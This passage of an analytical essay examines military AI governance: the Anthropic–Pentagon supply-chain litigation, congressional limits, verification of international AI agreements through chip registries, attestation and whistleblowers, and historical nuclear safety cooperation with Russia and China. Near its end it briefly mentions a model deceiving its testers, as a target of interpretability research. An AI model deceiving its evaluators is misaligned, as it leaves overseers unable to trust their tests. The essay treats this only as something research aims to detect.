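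Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought that the 2018 act required the same malicious intent as the older law, and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. Anthropic had made a similar argument, that "manipulate" would normally mean something underhand when listed with sabotage and malicious functions.

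The majority's reading fits one purpose of such a law, since a part that fails in battle is dangerous whatever its maker intended. But that reading covers a great many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asked whether a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

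The difference in wording only partly explains the different rulings, because Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted, despite looking at largely the same events. Lin found that he wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. They also disagreed about urgency, with the majority excusing the lack of notice partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

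In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a conflict. In September, Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). If other judges follow him, the courts will give developers little help in wartime, when the pressure on developers is likely to be greatest.

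On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, if necessary with all its active judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant this one because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

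Even if Anthropic loses again, the remaining penalty is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced in February. It applies to work on Pentagon contracts, so a contractor may still be able to use Claude in unrelated parts of its business, according to Mondaq. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the department had not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly. The courts did not preserve Anthropic's position as a military supplier, but Lin's ruling protects most of its other business.

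### What Congress has put into law

Under "any lawful use" contracts, the law is the main limit on the military, so Congress has more power than any developer. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply under every such contract at once, including those with companies that never wanted a limit. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the ban.

Congress has used this power sparingly. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version issued in January 2023 required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it did not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and the deputy secretary could waive the reviews in cases of urgent military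 need.

Trump's June order to update the directive needed no vote in Congress. The annual defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and uses. The Pentagon can still weaken the rules, but these provisions make it harder to do so quietly.

The 2025 act also declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, but it sets no penalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced bills on military AI, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such bills matter most if they become law before the armed forces depend on the uses they would restrict. Commanders could oppose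 a ban on something that already works in the field by pointing to lives it had saved.

### When another supplier steps in

People who think military control is inevitable can accept most of this and still argue that the companies' refusals made no difference, because the military could buy from other companies. Palantir replaced Google. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and within about two months the Pentagon had agreements with at least seven companies for its classified networks.

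Refusals by developers are a weak restraint on an army with many suppliers. Suppose each of four developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a certain use. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight developers, it falls to about 17 per cent. In practice, the decisions affect one another. Developers may find it easier to refuse if their rivals do too, but a company that has watched the government punish Anthropic has more reason to give in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Open models such as DeepSeek's further reduce the effect of refusals.

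A replacement may come later and on different terms. The Pentagon expected to need about seven months to move its classified work off Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. During those months, the department depended on the company it had called a danger. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but Anthropic did not get its terms. A seven-month delay could matter a good deal, but mainly if Congress uses the time to act or testers use it to find a fault.

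Changes in terms are harder to judge, because the public cannot verify them without seeing OpenAI's contract. The limits that OpenAI says it kept on surveillance and autonomous weapons are close to Anthropic's. If the contract does contain them, the Pentagon accepted from one supplier much of what it had refused from another. According to an article cited in Lin's ruling, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

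The dispute did improve public oversight. Because Anthropic sued, the government had to file its reasons for the designation and months of emails about the negotiations, which let Lin compare what officials had said in private and in public. Google's withdrawal from Maven produced no comparable record. Outsiders now know that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time, so the limits evidently allowed a good deal of military work.

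The cases suggest that when one company tries to keep a capability from the armed forces, they can usually get it from another supplier. Switching suppliers does not get them around a law that applies to every supplier, or a decision about who owns the laboratory.

### Which degrees are open to choice

Of the four degrees of integration, buying appears the least open to choice. Nixon stopped the military from acquiring one kind of weapon, but it could easily do without that weapon. A general ban on buying AI would be harder to pass and maintain, because the armed forces would be giving up products that every other large organisation uses.

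The terms of purchase are much more open. Anthropic's limits lasted only as long as the Pentagon accepted them, so private contracts are a weak way to protect such limits. Statutes would be stronger, and no ruling so far prevents Congress from writing them. The courts will still affect how much a developer risks by refusing terms that go beyond the law.

Institutional choices can partly change how far the military directs a technology. Congress can decide which projects get money and which officers may spend it, as it must for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. But a military with urgent requirements can also direct a civilian agency, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission. Civilians who want to resist need the president's support, and Truman supported them on custody of the bombs but not on the hydrogen bomb.

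Of the four, ownership is the most open to institutional choice. In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, Congress transferred the existing atomic programme from the army to civilian ownership, which has lasted for eighty years. The starting point is easier for frontier AI, because private companies already own the laboratories and the armed forces would have to take them over to change that.

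All four cases come from a country where a company can sue the defence department and sometimes win. A Chinese developer that refused the PLA's terms could not expect a court to help it, so Chinese choices about military AI lie mainly with the Communist Party's leaders. Those leaders can still put a laboratory under a civilian ministry or forbid a particular use, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the PLA had complied.

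## Can military and civilian AI be told apart and inspected?

Whether outsiders could check a promise by the PLA or the Pentagon depends on what they would have to inspect. A photograph may be enough to tell a battleship from a cargo ship, because only the battleship has heavy guns and armour. But a computer that plans air strikes can look exactly like one that plans deliveries.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. The first, which they call distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how armies and companies develop it, where armies deploy it, and how quickly someone could turn a civilian version into a weapon. If the uses look alike, a state can cheat without hiding its work, so its rival will want closer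 monitoring.

The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration affects what else inspectors would see. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may learn about every other ship there, but one who visits a uranium plant learns little about tanks. The two features give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
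|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreement possible with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

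Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Only two cases fell in the best cell and five in the worst. Those five produced one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

The most convincing evidence comes from technologies that moved between cells. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. The two governments could then limit missiles without inspections. Better spy satellites helped too, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that credited the physical differences between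 missiles and space rockets.

Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s, armies and companies were using satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon. Political hostility cannot fully explain the first failure, because the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

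Placing a technology in the table requires judgement, however. Chemical and biological weapons both have a small military role and a very large civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology among the niche cases, where a treaty with inspections supports their theory, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone, where the lack of inspections supports it. The theory is therefore better at showing what negotiators will struggle with than at predicting whether they will succeed.

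### Inspections that could help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections under an arms control agreement must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

In their model, a state that cheats has a chance λ of completing its weapon in each period. If it fails, inspectors have a chance τ of detecting the attempt. The cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, worth *S*, if inspectors catch it or the finished weapon gives it away. If we ignore the lower value of future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

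(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

where *G* is the military gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 100, inspectors need at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If *G* is 150, they need 67 per cent.

If inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also show a rival how to attack, an agreement is possible in the first case, with a detection rate between 39 and 50 per cent, but not in the second. If inspections revealed no secrets, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

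Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the information to overthrow him. Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of spies may not have been its only motive for obstructing inspections.

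The risk that inspections will expose military secrets depends on what else is at the site. Countries make fuel for nuclear bombs at a few large plants, where inspectors see little else of military value. But countries could assemble the bombs at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to enter many bases to check a ban on assembly.

### Placing five things in the table

Missile silos are the easiest kind of case for arms control. They have only one use, satellites can see them, and inspectors can count the warheads on a silo's missile without learning much about other forces, such as the navy.

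A pathogen laboratory belongs in the dead zone. It can use the same freezers, fermenters and microbes to research vaccines or weapons, and it can switch between them quickly. Inspectors could learn a drug company's trade secrets, or which diseases a country's soldiers have no protection against, even though few military units would ever handle biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to fall in the dead zone too, because inspectors could learn a system's purpose only by examining its inner workings, and because AI will have so many uses. This is persuasive for finished models, which armies and companies can copy and adapt. A frontier training run is more like uranium enrichment, because its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart but it is rare. One run may produce a model for both the Pentagon and a bank, so inspectors would learn little from knowing its purpose.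 But a run needs thousands of chips, and only a few companies can afford one. Inspectors would not need to know the purpose if an agreement limited the size of every run, as MIRI's draft does. The comparison with enrichment would no longer hold if developers learned to train equally capable models on a few dozen chips.

Targeting systems such as Maven fall in the dead zone. They run on ordinary servers, and farmers and insurers use similar software to analyse aerial images, so they are hard to identify from outside. An inspector would know at once that a system was military if she saw it in use, but she would have to enter a command post, where she might learn which sensors the army relies on and what they miss.

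A nuclear-command network is the hardest of the five to classify. Its bunkers and special aircraft have no close civilian equivalent, so it is easy to distinguish from civilian technology. It has one main task, but some of the American satellites it uses also serve conventional forces. It therefore fits best with warships, which are also distinguishable and have many military connections. States limited warships without inspections because they could count them from a distance. Coe and Vaynman's problem is probably worst for nuclear command, because nobody can tell from a distance whether an AI model is advising the officers in a bunker, and an inspector allowed inside might learn how to block a launch order.

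### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so compliance depends partly on what a laboratory intends to do with them. The treaty provides for no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

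Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also developed biological weapons for the armed forces. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, next to a pesticide factory, it built a plant that could produce anthrax by the tonne. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

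In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible for years.

The strongest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found equipment for testing how germs spread through the air, but their hosts denied working on weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to further visits that year, but these soon stopped, and it never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

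In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe find the same two problems in the dead zone.

An AI agreement that allowed "defensive" models and banned "offensive" ones would have the same weakness as the convention, because a state could describe almost any model as defensive. A limit on computing power would leave less room for argument, but inspectors would still have to find the computers.

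### Finding the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four checks. Suppose two states agree that developers will test every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Inspectors must confirm that a declared training run produced the declared model and that the model meets the rule. They must also confirm that the declared data centres are not secretly running other large jobs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so inspectors need to do all four well.

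The search for hidden data centres can begin with a chip registry, which gives each advanced chip an identity and records its owners and locations from manufacture to disposal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this practical for new chips because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But the study does not address politics. China is developing its own chips, so a registry would also need access to Chinese factories.

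Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to the data centres that house them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

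A registry also needs to be checked, since an owner may move a chip without telling anyone. One possible check is to measure how quickly the chip replies to a coded message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the message is sent came from no more than 400 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code and answers from another machine.

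Inspectors can also visit sites or inspect them by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site visits as established but invasive. It rates video inspections as somewhat less established, but they are intrusive mainly during setup. The study suggests using export controls to test methods that a later international agreement might need.

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as six electric kettles, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

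Electricity records have a similar limitation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a sixtieth of the level that satellites reliably detect. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would cause false alarms.

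Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail. A good registry would reduce this problem, because inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is running. One method is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of its work. The chip starts only with approved control software, which records the program and data the chip used and the model that resulted. The chip then signs the record with a secret key. Inspectors check the signature and compare the record with what the developer declared. A related technology, confidential computing, can let them test a model without seeing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has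 piloted it with Anthropic.

Attestation would give inspectors the most detailed view, but a government might be able to break the chips' security. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers cannot repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

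Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. A network tap records some of the data passing between chips, and power readings let inspectors estimate how much work the chips have done. The developer declares its training run and saves intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trust and check whether the results nearly match the developer's. Finally, they check that the declared jobs account for all the chips' working time.

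Inspectors can detect large lies about a computing run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. If 5 per cent of a long run is false and inspectors repeat 60 parts, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false part. If only 1 per cent is false, the chance falls to 45 per cent. These figures assume that repeating a false part always exposes it, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design data or code to produce a convincing match.

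The two sides also have to trust the monitoring devices, since a tap could contain a hidden transmitter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole group of chips and the outside world, without using any processor that both sides must trust. The recordings would give inspectors evidence about how known chips are used, but the method does not look for hidden chips.

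These methods are at very different stages. The ratings below draw mainly on Baker and colleagues and Ansari.

| Method | How ready it is | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Feasible soon if chipmakers and their governments cooperate | Divert chips on the way, or build a factory outside the agreement |
| Satellites and power records | Usable now for large sites | Disguise the building, or split the work among small sites |
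| Cloud companies' usage records | Available now | Use private computers, or rent from several companies |
| Site inspections | Usable now | Delay entry, or move the work elsewhere |
| Network taps, power meters and repeated runs | Need research, manufacturing and trials | Imitate the expected signals or results |
| Signed records and work limits built into chips | Need years of development | Exploit a flaw in the chip |
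| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Employ a few loyal people and watch them closely |

Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take about four more years to become widespread. Even if work began at once, such meters would be common only in five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make a registry harder to run.

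### Asking the people who work there

Until the technical methods are ready, inspectors would have to rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their company has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee who knows that a declaration is false could then say so without having to find a foreign official. Rewards and anonymous reporting might encourage more people to come forward.

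Frontier developers employ enough people for reports from staff to be a promising way to detect violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it would be only 18 per cent. Developers are already delegating more of their research to AI agents, so a secret project may need fewer people in future.

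The Soviet case suggests that even the larger figure may be too hopeful. Biopreparat had far more employees than a frontier laboratory, and about 15 years passed before Pasechnik defected. Soviet scientists could not travel freely and risked prison if they talked, so their decisions were not independent. Whistleblowers would probably protect an agreement better in the United States than in China, and Beijing might welcome that more than Washington would. Spies could reduce the imbalance, but neither side could openly check what the other's spies reported.

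### Which promises can be checked

Promises about large training clusters are the easiest to check. Inspectors could already visit declared sites and count the chips. With better devices, they could also estimate how much training each site had done and confirm that developers had tested the resulting models. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They doubt that any such system could hold back a particular capability forever, but it could give governments time to prepare defences.

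Classified data centres need their own inspection rules, because even a record of how busy the chips were could reveal military plans. But if an agreement exempted these sites, a government could move a forbidden training run into one. Negotiators could let inspectors count the chips and check that the connections between them are too slow for large-scale training, without seeing what the chips are computing. The military could still run finished models there, but it would have to do its large training runs at a site that inspectors could monitor more closely.

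A ban on AI for a particular military purpose would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors might look for weapons data in a frontier model's training material, but Baker and colleagues note that small systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. A developer could train such a system on too few chips for these methods to detect.

Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make battlefield decisions, but nobody has a good way to check whether a human made one. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program chose its target. An army could record each approval, but the record would not show whether the officer had thought about it. At best, it could cast doubt on a claim of careful review, for example if an officer approved 240 targets in an hour, an average of 15 seconds each. An army is unlikely to give its enemy such records during a war, and it could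 alter them before handing them over. A peacetime inspector could see that a weapon was set to wait for human approval, but would not know how long it would stay that way.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit observable behaviour instead of the technology itself. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar approach for autonomous ships and aircraft. Under such limits, a rival would learn of a violation only after it happened, and still would not know whether a person had ordered it.

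## Does sharing safety knowledge strengthen a rival's military?

American and Chinese inspectors would trust a monitoring device more if engineers from both countries had designed it together. But the engineers would also learn something about each other's chips and data centres. Any joint work on AI safety has the same problem, because knowledge that prevents accidents may also make a rival's weapons more dependable.

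Joint work has other risks. An American who explains how she tests models for hacking ability may reveal which American networks are vulnerable. Visiting scientists may be spies, or may tell spies at home what they saw. If both sides think the technology has become safer, they may build and use it faster.

The United States faced these risks when it considered helping the Soviet Union, and later China, to make their nuclear weapons safer.

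### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Around 1960 the United States had nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons assigned to NATO.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea publicly at a conference in Michigan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined the case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Ding and notes that both countries clearly gained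 from preventing accidental escalation, and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

The general idea of a PAL was to interrupt the arming circuit with a lock that only a code could open, and a competent Soviet engineer could work out the rest. Later American PALs disabled the weapon after several wrong codes and were buried inside it so that a thief could not easily bypass them. Detailed drawings of such a lock were more sensitive than the general idea because they might have shown how the warhead's firing system worked, or how to defeat the lock on a stolen American bomb. Complex devices also require practical skills that engineers learn by working together. Ding argues that rivals can share this kind of safety technology only if their experts have already built trust.

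PALs also had some military value. They let the United States keep weapons near the front, and on allied aircraft, with less fear of losing control. A rival with good locks could spread its weapons among more bases, where they would be harder to destroy. But that advantage to the rival was probably small compared with the benefit of a lower risk of unauthorised launch.

China asked for the same help, but the United States refused. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 and brought back a request for PAL technology. The Department of Energy turned it down, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, since China already had the weapons.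 By 1994, Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with PALs.

### Securing Russia's nuclear material

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia's weapons laboratories had trouble paying their staff and guarding their uranium and plutonium. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities and fear of punishment to protect this material, and some sites still tracked it with paper ledgers and wax seals. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited his laboratory's Russian counterpart in 1992. He later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a history of the cooperation between the American and Russian laboratories.

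The scientists began with joint experiments in basic physics, which let them get to know each other before they discussed anything sensitive. They then worked on protecting nuclear material. American laboratories helped Russian sites install detectors that sound an alarm if someone carries plutonium through a door, instruments that measure material without opening its container, and computerised record systems. A Russian bomb designer would have learned little about bombs from these.

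Measuring warhead parts could have revealed their design, so American and Russian engineers developed instruments with an "information barrier". Such an instrument might, for instance, show a green light to confirm that a container holds more than a stated amount of plutonium, without displaying the measurement. Inspectors of AI data centres would need something similar.

Some of the work did require the Russians to reveal secrets. Soviet experiments had left plutonium, perhaps enough for a dozen or more bombs, in tunnels at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, where scavengers were digging for copper cable. Russian scientists told their American and Kazakh colleagues where the plutonium was, and by 2012 the three countries had sealed it in.

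Critics had some evidence that American help reached Russian weapons programmes. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that a related scheme to support underemployed weapons scientists had paid some who were still working on Russian weapons. The money may have freed some of Russia's own funds for weapons, even if the scientists learned nothing useful. But nobody can count the thefts that better security prevented. Russia ended most of this cooperation in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea damaged relations.

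### The Chinese laboratory exchanges

The American laboratories tried something similar with China, though the two countries were less evenly matched. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China had conducted only 45 or 46 when testing stopped in 1996. Hecker acknowledged that the Chinese had more to learn from the exchange than the Russians did.

The State Department approved the programme in July 1994. Hecker wanted to start with basic science and include the safety of China's weapons, which he and his colleagues thought depended too much on careful handling. But Washington limited the programme to safeguards and non-proliferation, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

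American intelligence had already gained a good deal from contacts with China's weapons programme. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and according to Hecker, their hosts knew it. When Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, he learned far more about the programme than the United States had ever been told.

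That same week, however, China tested a device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. Hui Zhang's 2025 history of Chinese testing, which Hecker cites, describes the test as a step towards smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile. In July 1996 China tested a device with explosives less likely to go off in an accident. China was therefore making its warheads safer and more effective in the same series of tests. If Washington had let American scientists help make Chinese weapons safer, it might have been hard to avoid helping to make them more effective too.

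### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended after a committee led by Republican congressman Christopher Cox reported in 1999. The committee began by investigating whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles, then turned to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some about six other warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American weapons and could use parts of those designs in its next missiles.

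In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious. In September 2000 the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

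Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and said its conclusions went beyond its evidence. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with the report that Chinese spies had obtained classified information and that this had probably sped up parts of China's weapons work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no sign yet of any effect on the weapons China had deployed. It also wanted the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before ending them.

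The informant came forward two years before the joint projects began, so those projects did not cause the loss he described. But Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, so a leak could have occurred through earlier contacts. Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at the laboratory. He has a personal stake in the matter, since he ran Los Alamos for much of the period and had proposed the exchanges.

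Parts of Hecker's account could support the sceptics. He thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories organised research, trained people and kept a reliable arsenal without testing, more than it wanted particular secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker uses this to argue that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts. But if knowing how to run a laboratory stays useful for longer than a stolen drawing, open scientific contact may have helped China's weapons programme more than some of its spying.

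When the exchanges ended, the United States lost direct contact with China's nuclear weapons complex. American agencies had discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off ties with the laboratories. In the 2000s the Chinese general responsible for nuclear weapons research was willing to resume if Washington stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". American laboratories kept working with Chinese civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. But without direct contact, they could not tell how much of the improvement reached the weapons complex.

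According to Hecker, China's weapons laboratory had also worked with Russia's since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons-relevant science rather than security, and was still doing so in 2020. The United States had therefore lost insight into the Chinese programme without cutting China off from foreign expertise. Official American cooperation with China on nuclear security has since stalled, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI helped to hold an unofficial meeting on the subject near Beijing in July 2026.

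### Which AI safety research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on technical AI safety. Their joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. The researchers consider these risks for four kinds of work that governments or scientists had already begun or proposed.

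| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming a claim about a model or computer need not improve either | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware, or a rival may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and good practice | Both sides write down what they already know | A government may push for standards that favour its own companies |
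| Shared infrastructure | Researchers can use the same tools and compare results | A rival may use the computers for other work or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Each side can understand and build on the other's tests | Tests may reveal dangerous knowledge or ways to get more out of a model |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the less difficult areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not advise against the other two. They also suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, so that a back door is harder to hide.

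RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the PAL case to argue that the United States may want to make its competitors safer, but suggests it may be less risky to avoid technical work and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. The two analyses therefore agree about protocols but not about verification, which is technical. If governments follow RAND, each would have to develop its own monitoring devices and persuade the other to trust them.

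Protocols are safe to share mainly because they contain little new information, which may also limit their value. They can still help if the two countries have similar knowledge but apply it differently. With a common definition of an AI incident, for example, American and Chinese developers would know which failures to report without learning how to build a better model.

Bucknall and colleagues based their comparison on judgement rather than measurements, and did not compare the benefits of work in each area. Their categories are also broad, so a government deciding what its scientists may discuss would have to look at particular kinds of research.

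### Evaluation methods

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The software that runs the test is fairly safe to share, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its own, called Inspect. The questions can be more dangerous to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps a novice would find difficult, so it could also help a novice make one.

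Testers also try to get the best performance out of a model, to learn how much harm it could do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers then built the technique into some of their products. A rival's military could immediately use a similar discovery to improve its own models.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China therefore covers one of the harder areas to share. The two governments could begin with tests for false or biased answers, or with ways to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions. They could leave tests of cyberattack or weapons knowledge to their own security agencies and exchange only general conclusions, but each side would then have to trust the other's results without checking them.

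### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the numbers and calculations inside a model to try to work out how it produces its answers. They hope to detect, for example, whether a model is deceiving its testers. Their methods can have military uses, though Bucknall and colleagues do not assess this field.

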